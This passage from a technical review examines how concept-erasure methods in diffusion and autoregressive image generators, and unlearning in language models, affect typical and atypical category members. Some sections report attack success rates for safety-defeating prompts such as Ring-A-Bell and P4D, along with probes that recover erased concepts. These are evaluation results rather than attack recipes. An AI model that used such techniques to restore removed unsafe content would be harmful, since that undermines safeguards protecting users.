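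Even the best of these methods lost about a third of the objects that should have stayed. The loss grew as more concepts were removed, which matches the third prediction. When Tu and colleagues removed only objects, increasing the number removed from 10 to 20 lowered recognition of the kept objects from 93.4% to 82.5% with their method and from 92.9% to 79.9% with MACE.

Grouping the species contributed little to this result. As with paired prompts, the benefit comes from specifying what should stay. When Tu and colleagues erased each concept separately but still protected its parent concept, removal and preservation hardly changed, though the add-ons needed four times as much storage. When they also dropped the protection, average recognition of the objects and celebrities meant to be kept fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

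The 100 kept objects include ten other birds, such as the hummingbird and the toucan, but the published score combines all 100. Separate scores would show whether erasing nine birds reduces performance on the other ten birds more than on unrelated objects such as the forklift.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, define membership by the picture and not by the prompt. They compute the average CLIP similarity, $s_C(x)$, between a picture $x$ and short descriptions of the concept, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". Pictures that score 0.22 or less count as outside and receive no penalty. Above that cut-off, the penalty $E(x)$ rises exponentially. Training aims for a model whose probability of drawing $x$ for a prompt $y$ is

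$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}.$$

Pictures without a penalty keep their old proportions relative to one another, so the method needs no replacement concept.

The cut-off is essential. Tests with Pikachu used a vision-language model to measure how often the edit removed the character and how often related and unrelated concepts survived.

| Version | Pikachu removed | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
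|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 8% | 49% |
| Cut-off at 0.22 | 99% | 76% | 88% |
| Cut-off, plus training prompts for related concepts | 99% | 84% | 88% |

Without a cut-off, every picture with the slightest resemblance to Pikachu receives some penalty. Suppression weakens with distance from the target but never reaches zero, as in the exemplar formula. Erasing objects removed more of the related concepts than erasing characters did, which George and colleagues attribute to the close links between objects and their neighbours. Across apples, bananas, golf balls and cats, TILDE removed 97% of the targets and kept 72% of related concepts, whereas UCE removed 62% and kept 87%.

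A boundary of this kind could create a typicality gradient. Suppose an engineer erases "bird", and pictures of robins score 0.26 while pictures of penguins score 0.21 (both scores are invented). Only the robin pictures would be penalised. Roy and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP can give higher scores to typical animals, at least compared with very atypical ones. TILDE's published tests don't include atypical members.

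### Newer image generators

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which share an architecture and a text encoder. The results seem to hold for versions up to 2.1. Saha and colleagues' averages barely changed between versions, and Li and colleagues report that TICoE worked consistently on 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

Results for later diffusion models are more mixed. The researchers also tested the multi-centre method on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompts designed to defeat safety measures.

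| Share of attacks that succeeded, before and after | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 71% to 7% | 53% to 24% | 65% to 31% |
| P4D prompts | 91% to 15% | 71% to 17% | 72% to 9% |

The method removed about 90% of the successful Ring-A-Bell attacks on the oldest model but only about half on the newer two. On the P4D prompts, it did at least as well on version 3.5 as on 1.4. Version 3.5 uses several text encoders, including one not from CLIP, so distances measured in the old encoder may not predict which words an edit affects.

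Autoregressive image generators differ more fundamentally because they represent a picture as a sequence of visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predict one token at a time, as a language model predicts text. Many handle text and picture tokens in the same network. The UCE formula edits separate cross-attention matrices, so it doesn't apply directly to these models.

*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapted ESD's reversed guidance to three such models. At each position in the sequence, the original model predicts the next token with and without the erased prompt, and training pushes the edited model away from the difference. A direct translation of ESD failed because the two predictions came from separately generated pictures, which soon had little in common. Training ruined the model's pictures before it removed the Coca-Cola logo. *OBLIVIATE* solved this by making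 both predictions from the same unfinished picture.

The residual rates below, calculated from their results, differ greatly between concepts.

| Model | Nudity | Gore | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Emu3-Gen | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.002 |

The pattern fits the idea that broad concepts need more than one starting point, since gore can take many forms while a brand has one name and one design. But the studies used different detectors for the three concepts, and the gore detector also flags other inappropriate content.

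Shakibania and colleagues also varied the erased prompt, which tests more directly whether the gradient starts at that prompt. They compared a short prompt with a detailed one for explicit content, and "Coca-Cola logo" with a description of flowing white handwriting on a red background. The figures measure how often the concept still appeared.

| Model | Explicit content, short prompt | Explicit content, detailed prompt | Coca-Cola, name | Coca-Cola, description |
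|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 6.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| Emu3-Gen | 27.8% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 91.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 8.2% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 19.6% |

Erasing the logo's description left most of the logos in Emu3-Gen, even though the description fits them well. Similarly, in Stable Diffusion, erasing a name left many pictures that a description could still produce. For explicit content, which has no single standard name or appearance, the detailed prompt worked better in all three models.

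Erasing several instances may be harder in these models. Shakibania and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each of five object classes in Janus-Pro and merged them. None of the erased objects appeared when one or two classes were erased, but they appeared in 12% of pictures with three classes, 25% with four and 48% with five. Saha and colleagues had better results erasing variants one at a time, but their procedure edits the same model repeatedly, whereas merged add-ons can weaken one another.

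## Measurements inside models after removal

An edit can steer a model away from a concept while leaving it able to draw that concept. Counting how many generated pictures show the concept can't fully reveal whether that ability remains, so some researchers have measured what happens inside the model or tried to produce the concept without using its name.

### Is the erased word off-centre?

The AEGIS study by Li and colleagues includes a small diagnostic experiment on the word "nudity". It compares words by the noise that the denoising network predicts for them at the very start of generation, when the picture is still pure noise:

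$$d(c_i,c_j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T\mid c_j)\rVert^2$$

If $\theta$ is also the original model, $d$ measures how differently that model treats two words. If $\theta$ is the edited model and both words are the same, $d$ measures how much the edit changed the model's treatment of that word.

In the original model, "nudity" was close to "naked" and much further from "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". When Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, but those for the other three words changed little. The unedited model produced nudity for every prompt in a set of ordinary prompts, and the edited model still did so for 20.42% of them. With AdvUnlearn, the rate was 15%.

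Li and colleagues infer that "nudity" lies away from the semantic centre of its group, and that erasing it leaves the centre intact. The best examples would then survive and the outlying ones would disappear, which is the reverse of the typicality hypothesis. Li and colleagues call this idea a guess and are inconsistent about it, blaming an erased word too far from the centre in one place and a target too close to it in another.

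The measurements support the simpler conclusion that the edit moved the nearest word most, as the suppression gradient predicts. They don't show that "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" are at the centre of a category. With only five words, the centre depends heavily on which words the researchers chose. Suppose "nudity" lies at 0 on a line, "naked" at 1 and the others at 6, 7 and 8. The average is 4.4, far from "nudity", but adding four more synonyms at 1, such as "nude" and "undressed", moves it to 2.9.

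Li and colleagues also tested a remedy. ESD pushes the model away from the erased word, and they replaced that word in the push with a learned vector $c'$, which they describe as approximating the centre. This lowered the share of ordinary prompts that still produced nudity from 20.42% to 6.38%. But the search for $c'$ minimises

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t\mid c_e)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_e)\rVert^2 ,$$

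and both terms refer only to the erased word $c_e$, as the edited and the original model treat it. The best possible prediction is the midpoint between those two, wherever "sexual" and "erotic" happen to lie. Before training starts the two coincide, and the midpoint is simply "nudity". The improvement is large, but it may come from having a target that moves during training, not from finding a centre.

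The full method also worked well on Van Gogh's style and on churches, but Li and colleagues published the distances only for nudity, using five words and one noise step. A better test would use dozens of words and several noise steps to check whether leakage depends on a word's distance from the erased word or from the group's average.

### Steered away or destroyed

Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether a concept survives removal, using what they call probes. A probe tests for the erased concept without relying on its name. If the model then draws the concept, the edit had only stopped the name from leading to it. In one type of probe, a program searches for an input that brings the concept back. In another, the original model starts a picture and the edited model finishes it. A third type adds extra randomness while the picture forms.

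The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over the ten objects and three art styles. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

| Method | Name | Learned input | Picture started by the original model | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts |
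|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With a suitable input, the model edited with UCE still drew the concept in 71% of pictures. The unedited model drew it in 78% in the picture-completion test, so UCE seems to have blocked the concept's name but left most of the ability to draw it. Gradient ascent removed much more, but the model then drew unrelated concepts recognisably only about half the time.

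Researchers fit the learned input to example pictures of the concept, so the input may supply some of what the edited model lacks. A picture started by the original model already contains a rough layout. The randomness probe has neither problem, but Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, which raises its figures. Still, UCE and both versions of ESD were above 20% on all three probes in the table and gradient ascent was below 4%, so the contrast doesn't depend on any single probe.

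Some other methods are harder to classify because they resisted some tests but not others. STEREO resisted the learned inputs and the randomness, but the concept returned in 21% of pictures when the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and in 3% when it did only the first 5. RECE let the concept through with a learned input but mostly resisted a different automatic search (7.2%).

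Lu and colleagues also had the edited models fill in the missing part of a picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, but its input also included the rest of the picture, so these figures are weak evidence of what the model had added.

They then gradually increased the strength of each edit and looked at what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, often close to the original. The two versions of ESD produced more varied images, closer to what the model generates without a prompt. If the same holds for members of a category, a model with "penguin" removed might generate some other bird, and a test using a "bird" detector would wrongly count the removal as a failure.

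These results are fairly strong evidence that UCE, ESD-x and RECE leave the centre of a concept intact. A classifier could recognise the churches and golf balls that came back, so they were probably not very unusual, although nobody rated them for typicality. The study can't show whether typical members are lost before atypical ones, because it erased and tested each concept as a whole.

### Erasing an average

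Other research removes concepts from a network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Most of it concerns language models, and the concept is usually an attribute, such as a person's gender, that engineers don't want a classifier to use. This work is relevant here because an exact theorem describes what one of its methods removes.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a theorem about vectors with class labels, such as "bird" and "not bird". A linear classifier scores each vector using a weighted sum of its coordinates. The theorem states that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, exactly when all the classes have the same mean vector. Convex loss functions include the usual ones for training classifiers.

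Half of the proof is short. With a convex loss $\mathcal L$, replacing every vector in a class by the class's mean can't raise the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal L(Wx+b,z)\mid z\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathcal L\bigl(W\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]+b,\;z\bigr)$$

If all the means are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every vector the same score, so no weights $W$ can improve on a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues also show that if the means differ, some linear classifier achieves a lower loss than a constant guess.

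LEACE makes the class means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, removes the directions in which the class means differ, then undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two classes.

In prototype theory terms, LEACE erases the prototype. It moves the average bird onto the average non-bird but keeps the differences among birds. The example below uses invented coordinates for six animals.

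| Animal | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | (2, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Robin | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ostrich | (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Hedgehog | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Rabbit | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fox | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Before removal, the birds' mean was (2, 0) and the mammals' was (0, 0). Both are now (1, 0). The robin, which was the average bird, now has the same coordinates as the rabbit, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the ostrich and the hummingbird are still further from the shared mean than any mammal, so a nonlinear classifier that squares the second coordinate and applies a threshold of 4 will recognise both.

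The typicality hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it appears only because the birds here are more spread out than the mammals. In practice "not bird" covers nearly everything, so non-birds may well be more spread out than birds. Suppose there are equal numbers of birds and non-birds, and both groups follow bell curves around the same middle, with a standard deviation of 1 for birds and 3 for non-birds. Something exactly in the middle then has a 75% chance of being a bird, and something two units out has a 34% chance. Typical birds would be the easiest to recognise after erasure. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect either order.

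In the example, a linear rule that calls anything above 2 on the second coordinate a bird gets four of the six animals right, while a constant guess gets three. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to convex losses, because the number of correct answers isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about scores that measure how well a classifier ranks pairs.

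Experiments by Belrose and colleagues suggest that differences between means carry a lot of the information that models use. They removed the mean differences between parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left the error at 0.69.

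### Erasing differences in spread

To hide the ostrich as well, a method has to remove nonlinear information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) does this using a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. The measure takes a large family of smooth functions of the vector and of the label, and sums the squares of how strongly they vary together. One such function could be distance from the middle, which identifies the ostrich. With a suitable family, the measure is zero only if the vector contains no information about the label. The paper's method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that lower this measure step by step and are also trained to preserve other useful information.

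Tests of Obliviator used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover gender from short biographies and race from social media posts after removal. Even the best earlier method left these classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them down to about chance. The loss of other useful information varied with the data and the model. On the biographies, recognising a person's profession became noticeably harder with vectors from BERT, but only slightly harder with vectors from a much larger DeepSeek model when the method could use the profession labels.

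Belrose and colleagues conjectured that erasing a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without damage is intractable in general, because a network could in principle hide the information like a cipher. Obliviator defeats several classifiers, but this doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns all of them. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also calls the problem largely open. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee for networks whose encoded vector is independent of the concept and which can still reconstruct the original from that vector and the concept's label.

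Erasure is harder to use in an image generator because the edited vector has to go back into the network. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number of coordinates from its input. MANCE can be added to other erasure methods to keep the edited vectors close to ones that occur naturally.

If a method of this kind fully succeeded, the robin, the ostrich and the hummingbird would all become unrecognisable as birds, leaving no typicality gradient. An incomplete method could affect typical birds more than atypical ones, or the reverse. The published tests don't show which happens, because the gender and race categories in their datasets have no human typicality ratings.

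### Suppressing individual features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Training keeps nearly all the features at zero for any given input. Many of the others respond to one recognisable thing, such as butterflies, so people can interpret them.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use such features to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They record each feature's average activation on pictures of the concept and on other pictures, and select the features that respond much more strongly to the concept. For objects, this gave about two features each. While the model generates a picture, their software checks each selected feature $f_i$ at every position and changes it as follows:

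$$f_i\;\rightarrow\;\gamma\,\mu_i^{\text{concept}}\,f_i\quad\text{if } f_i>\mu_i,\qquad \gamma<0$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average over all the example pictures, and $\mu_i^{\text{concept}}$ is its average over the pictures of the concept. The negative $\gamma$ reverses the feature instead of switching it off. A feature below $\mu_i$ is unchanged.

On a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, SAeUron removed objects from 84% of pictures and kept other objects recognisable in 90%. ESD removed 92% and kept 56%, and UCE removed 94% and kept 39%. SalUn did better than SAeUron on both measures. SAeUron did much better on artistic styles, with 97% removed and 99% of other styles kept.

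The features respond at least in part to what is forming in the picture. The butterfly features were active only where a butterfly was appearing, whatever the style. A method like SAeUron should therefore depend less on wording than methods that edit how a word affects the picture. If a description of a loyal companion with a wagging tail starts to produce a dog, the dog features should become active and SAeUron should suppress them. Cywiński and Deja didn't test such descriptions, but SAeUron lost little of its effect when they searched automatically for prompts that restore the concept.

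An odd-looking dog that activates the dog features weakly will get a weaker push, because the push is proportional to $f_i$. The cut-off probably leaves few dogs entirely unchanged. If a feature has an average strength of 1 on dogs and 0 on the other 19 objects, its overall average is 0.05, and a dog that activates it at 0.1 is still above that. *SAEmnesia* (2025) raises the related concern that one concept may be spread over several features, and proposes training the autoencoder with labels to prevent this.

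### Members with a feature of their own

A general feature can also fail to respond to some members at all. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this when studying how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, represents the first letters of words. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and responded to most such words, but not to "short". The autoencoder had a separate feature for "short", which supplied the "starts with S" information instead. This feature pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so its contribution was about the same. When the researchers removed its component in that direction, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

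Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it arises because training a sparse autoencoder favours solutions with fewer active features. Since every penguin is a bird, an autoencoder could represent a penguin with two active features, "bird" and "penguin". But it can reconstruct the same vector with only "penguin" active, by building the bird direction into that feature. "Bird" then comes to mean "bird, except penguins". They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder learned all four correctly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

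They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report that it also occurs in autoencoders trained on visual data, and describe a softer form that varies by degree.

Suppressing only the general "bird" feature should therefore miss birds that have their own features, and these can be typical birds. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) illustrates absorption with a feature for "animal except dog", although dogs are typical animals. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that does not activate on "Lily". An autoencoder has a limited number of features, so they probably represent things that are common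 or distinctive in its training data.

SAeUron might still remove some of these members, because it selects features by their average activation on example pictures. Suppose an engineer generates 80 pictures of "a bird", of which 30 show robins and 2 show penguins, and each species has its own feature that activates at a strength of 4 only when that species is shown. The robin feature then averages 1.5 and the penguin feature 0.1, so the method is likely to select the robin feature and miss the penguin feature.

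| Bird | Has its own feature | Common in the example pictures | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Removed, through its own feature |
| Penguin | Yes | No | Survives |
| An obscure finch | No | No | Removed, through the general feature |

For well-known birds, this explanation predicts nearly the same result as the typicality hypothesis, but for a different reason. The penguin would survive because the model has learned to draw it well but seldom does so when prompted for "a bird". An obscure finch would disappear, even though people may consider it just as poor an example of a bird. The benchmark that Cywiński and Deja used can't test this, because its prompts name the erased object. A simple check would be to add penguins to the example pictures. If absorption is the cause, the method should select the penguin feature and remove penguins with little effect on robins.

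## Evidence from language models and from training data

Engineers also remove knowledge from language models, usually to protect privacy or make a model less dangerous. Researchers can ask these models for the same fact in many ways and, for a few models, count how often the fact appeared in the training data. Both tests are difficult with image models.

### One fact, three kinds of question

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark built around four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, with three kinds of question about each fact.

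| Kind of question | Example | In SUITE's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Yes |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Yes |
| Indirect | How long into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen? | No |

Every question has 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as retained if the model answers any of them correctly. Each fact accounts for four percentage points.

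The table shows three methods applied to the Challenger disaster in a small Llama model. RMU changes one layer so that text about the topic produces activations pointing in a random direction. NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, and JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, trains the model to refuse. The narrow training data follows the design of an earlier dataset and contains only direct questions about the disaster.

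| Method | Training data | Known by direct question | Known by direct or indirect question | Known by reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| RMU | Narrow | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| RMU | SUITE | 8% | 68% | 96% |
| NPO | Narrow | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| NPO | SUITE | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | Narrow | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| JensUn++ | SUITE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RMU's effect seems to depend on a single word. After narrow training, the model produced gibberish when asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. Peleg and colleagues found that every capitalised "Challenger" triggered RMU, while "challenger" did not. Reverse and indirect questions leave out the name, so RMU mostly fails to block them. An engineer who tested only with direct questions would miss this and conclude that RMU had removed nearly everything.

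SUITE's training data includes reverse questions, which probably explains why NPO's figure for reverse questions fell from 92% to 0%. Neither training set includes indirect questions. After narrow training with NPO, indirect questions revealed three facts that direct questions had missed, compared with one after SUITE training, but this difference is too small to mean much.

The results for image models look similar to those for language models. After MACE erased an object's name from Stable Diffusion, the residual rate was about 0.01 for the name and 0.38 for a long description. For RMU with narrow training, it was 0.04 for direct questions and 0.87 once indirect ones were added. The damage to neighbouring concepts is also similar. After narrow training, the share of correct answers about the shuttle Challenger itself, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to between 0% and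 16% across six methods, while the share for more distant topics fell from 48% to between 19% and 45%.

The analogy is limited because a fact isn't a category. People can rate a penguin as a poor example of a bird, but it makes no sense to ask how good an example "73 seconds" is. The three questions aren't category members either, but different ways of asking for the same answer. An indirect question is therefore like describing an ordinary dog without using the word "dog", rather than asking for an unusual dog. SUITE provides evidence about unusual wording but not about typicality.

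### Frequent facts are harder to remove

Typical members of a category are often also common ones, so an apparent effect of typicality might be an effect of frequency. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) isolated frequency in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varying wordings. A program chose everyone's birthday, university and employer at random, so the frequent people differed from the others only in how often they appeared.

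The researchers then removed facts using only questions, such as which company a person worked for. They tested the models on those questions and on completing sentences from the biographies. In the smallest model, gradient ascent on employers lowered the score on questions to below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. But the model still scored about 20 points higher on completing frequent people's biographies than infrequent people's. The effect of frequency persisted in models up to ten times as large. In the larger models, removal also suppressed more of the answers while leaving more of the biographies intact.

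Refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", was the exception. It left biography completion at 98% or above for both groups, as one would expect from a very narrow edit.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared within 200 tokens of each other.

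| Kind of fact | Median count, rare facts | Median count, frequent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

For the same loss of other abilities, the model forgot more of the rare facts than of the frequent ones. Its answers about frequent facts sometimes got worse, but even then it scored at least 99% on true-or-false questions about them. The OLMo results agree with those from the experiment with invented people, but the OLMo comparison is less well controlled because France differs from Aruba in more than how often people write about it.

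How often an entity appears in training data may also affect how facts about it leak after unlearning. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested popular and niche entities from technology, sport and entertainment. After unlearning, models brought up the erased name in their reasoning at rates above 74% for popular entities and 0% for niche ones, but their accuracy on the niche entities' attributes was still 60% to 90%. A test that looked only for the name would have wrongly counted the niche entities as erased. These rates are not adjusted for how often models produced the names before unlearning, and models probably name popular entities more readily to begin with.

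If the same holds for images, robins should be hard to remove because they appear so often in the training data. That would work against the typicality hypothesis.

### Well-connected facts

A fact can also have a central position because it connects to many others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators. They drew a network linking people and things that appear together in the source texts, then scored each question by the entities it names:

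$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n\,\in\,x} f_n\times 0.85^{\,h_n}$$

Here $f_n$ is the number of times entity $n$ appears in the question, and $h_n$ is the number of steps from that entity to the nearest main character or leading senator. Mentioning Harry once adds 1, and mentioning someone two steps away adds 0.72. The weights decrease exponentially with distance, as similarity does in the exemplar model.

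The study compared two removal methods on four models. WHP retrains the model to give generic continuations instead of the unwanted ones. GA+KL uses gradient ascent to make the unwanted text less likely and penalizes changes to other output.

| | Correlation between a question's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before removal | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

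Shah and colleagues read the WHP result as evidence that connections still help a fact survive. The result could equally come from a method that treats all facts alike. Suppose half the questions are central, with 80% recalled, and half are peripheral, with 40% recalled. The correlation between centrality and recall is then 0.41. If removal halves both rates, to 40% and 20%, the correlation falls to 0.22, although the residual rate is 0.5 for both groups.

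The reversal under GA+KL is harder to explain away, because central facts began with an advantage and ended with a disadvantage, so they must have lost more. Shah and colleagues suggest that central facts share parameters with many other unwanted facts, so gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly. Of these language-model results, this is the closest to what the typicality hypothesis predicts. But it is weak evidence, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and nobody rated the facts for typicality.

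Shah and colleagues also reworded low-scoring questions to name more entities without changing their meaning. The rewording raised recall from 11% to 69% in models treated with WHP and lowered it from 13% to 4% in models treated with GA+KL. They take this as proof that the structure of the knowledge has a causal effect. The experiment does show that wording has an effect, but it can't show that a model stores central facts differently, because the stored fact was the same before and after the rewording.

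Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* that repetition can even make removal easier. They taught models invented facts, using either one description or three paraphrases per fact. The models trained on paraphrases later gave a better trade-off between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest. Removal was harder when the same passage contained both target facts and facts to be kept.

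This result seems to conflict with the one from the invented biographies, but the two studies made different comparisons. Krishnan and colleagues made some people more frequent than others within a single model. Wu and colleagues gave every fact in a model the same number of descriptions, so the facts meant to be kept also became more robust, which may be why the trade-off improved. They also added their facts to models that had already finished their main training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both text and images, unlearning destroys such late additions much faster than knowledge from the original training. Late additions may therefore be a poor guide to how unlearning affects a concept like "bird", which models learn from many examples during their main training.

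### Why models memorise odd examples

Research on image classifiers seems to support the opposite view, that atypical examples are the hardest to remove. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposes a theory of why classifiers memorise. It treats a class as a mixture of many small groups. Pictures of birds, for instance, cover many species, in close-up or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. Even a large dataset will then contain many groups represented by a single picture.

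Suppose a dataset has only one picture of a penguin. Pictures of robins and sparrows aren't enough for a classifier to identify it as a bird, so the classifier has to memorise the label. This helps if more penguins appear later, but is useless if the picture was a one-off. A single picture isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise the label in both. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A classifier that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible one.

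Feldman measures memorisation by comparing models trained with and without an example:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained without } i]$$

If a model recognises a robin picture 99% of the time after training on it and 98% of the time without training on it, the score is 0.01. For a lone penguin, the figures might be 95% and 30%, a score of 0.65. In this research, "atypical" means rare or isolated in the data, whether or not people would judge the penguin a poor example of a bird.

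### Two standards of success

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) computed these memorisation scores for two standard collections of small pictures. They then tried to unlearn the 3,000 least memorised pictures, 3,000 in the middle and the 3,000 most memorised. Most methods did worse the more memorised the pictures were.

They judged the unlearned model by how closely it matched a model retrained from scratch without the deleted pictures. Their score multiplies three factors, one each for the deleted, kept and new pictures. Each factor is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the two models on those pictures. Krishnan and colleagues instead counted removal as successful if the model stopped producing the answer.

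The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In a hypothetical example, someone deletes some pictures of robins and penguins from the training data, leaving many other robin pictures but hardly any of penguins.

| Deleted pictures recognised as birds | Robins | Penguins |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained without them | 97% | 30% |
| After a faster unlearning method | 95% | 60% |
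| Gap from the retrained model | 2 points | 30 points |
| Residual rate | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Robins were easy to unlearn and penguins hard when the result was compared with the retrained model. However, the gap from the retrained model on robins would be only 3 points even without any unlearning. When judged by whether the model still recognises birds, the method failed almost completely on robins and did somewhat better on penguins.

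Zhao and colleagues observed the same pattern. The original model already scored well on the least memorised pictures, and after several of the methods were applied it still classified nearly all of them correctly. Accuracy on the most memorised pictures could fall substantially. Both studies therefore find that the models keep common things and lose rare ones, but they disagree about whether it counts as a failure when a common example, such as a robin, survives.

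Methods that train the model on wrong labels showed the opposite trend in Zhao and colleagues' score. They pushed accuracy on ordinary pictures below that of the retrained model, which lowered their scores. That lower accuracy would be desirable if the goal were to remove birds entirely.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for two goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, as when a person withdraws their data. Unlearning removes everything the examples represent, and is judged against a model that never saw *any* instance of the concept. In their illustration, the examples to forget are two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but no longer recognises the star. After unlearning, it recognises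 no circles or stars at all.

Concept removal is unlearning in this sense, so it has failed if robins survive the removal of "bird". For privacy, it makes sense to let some knowledge survive. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that many users train jointly. A model retrained without one user's data still classified most of that data correctly, and they argue that knowledge shared with the remaining users should stay.

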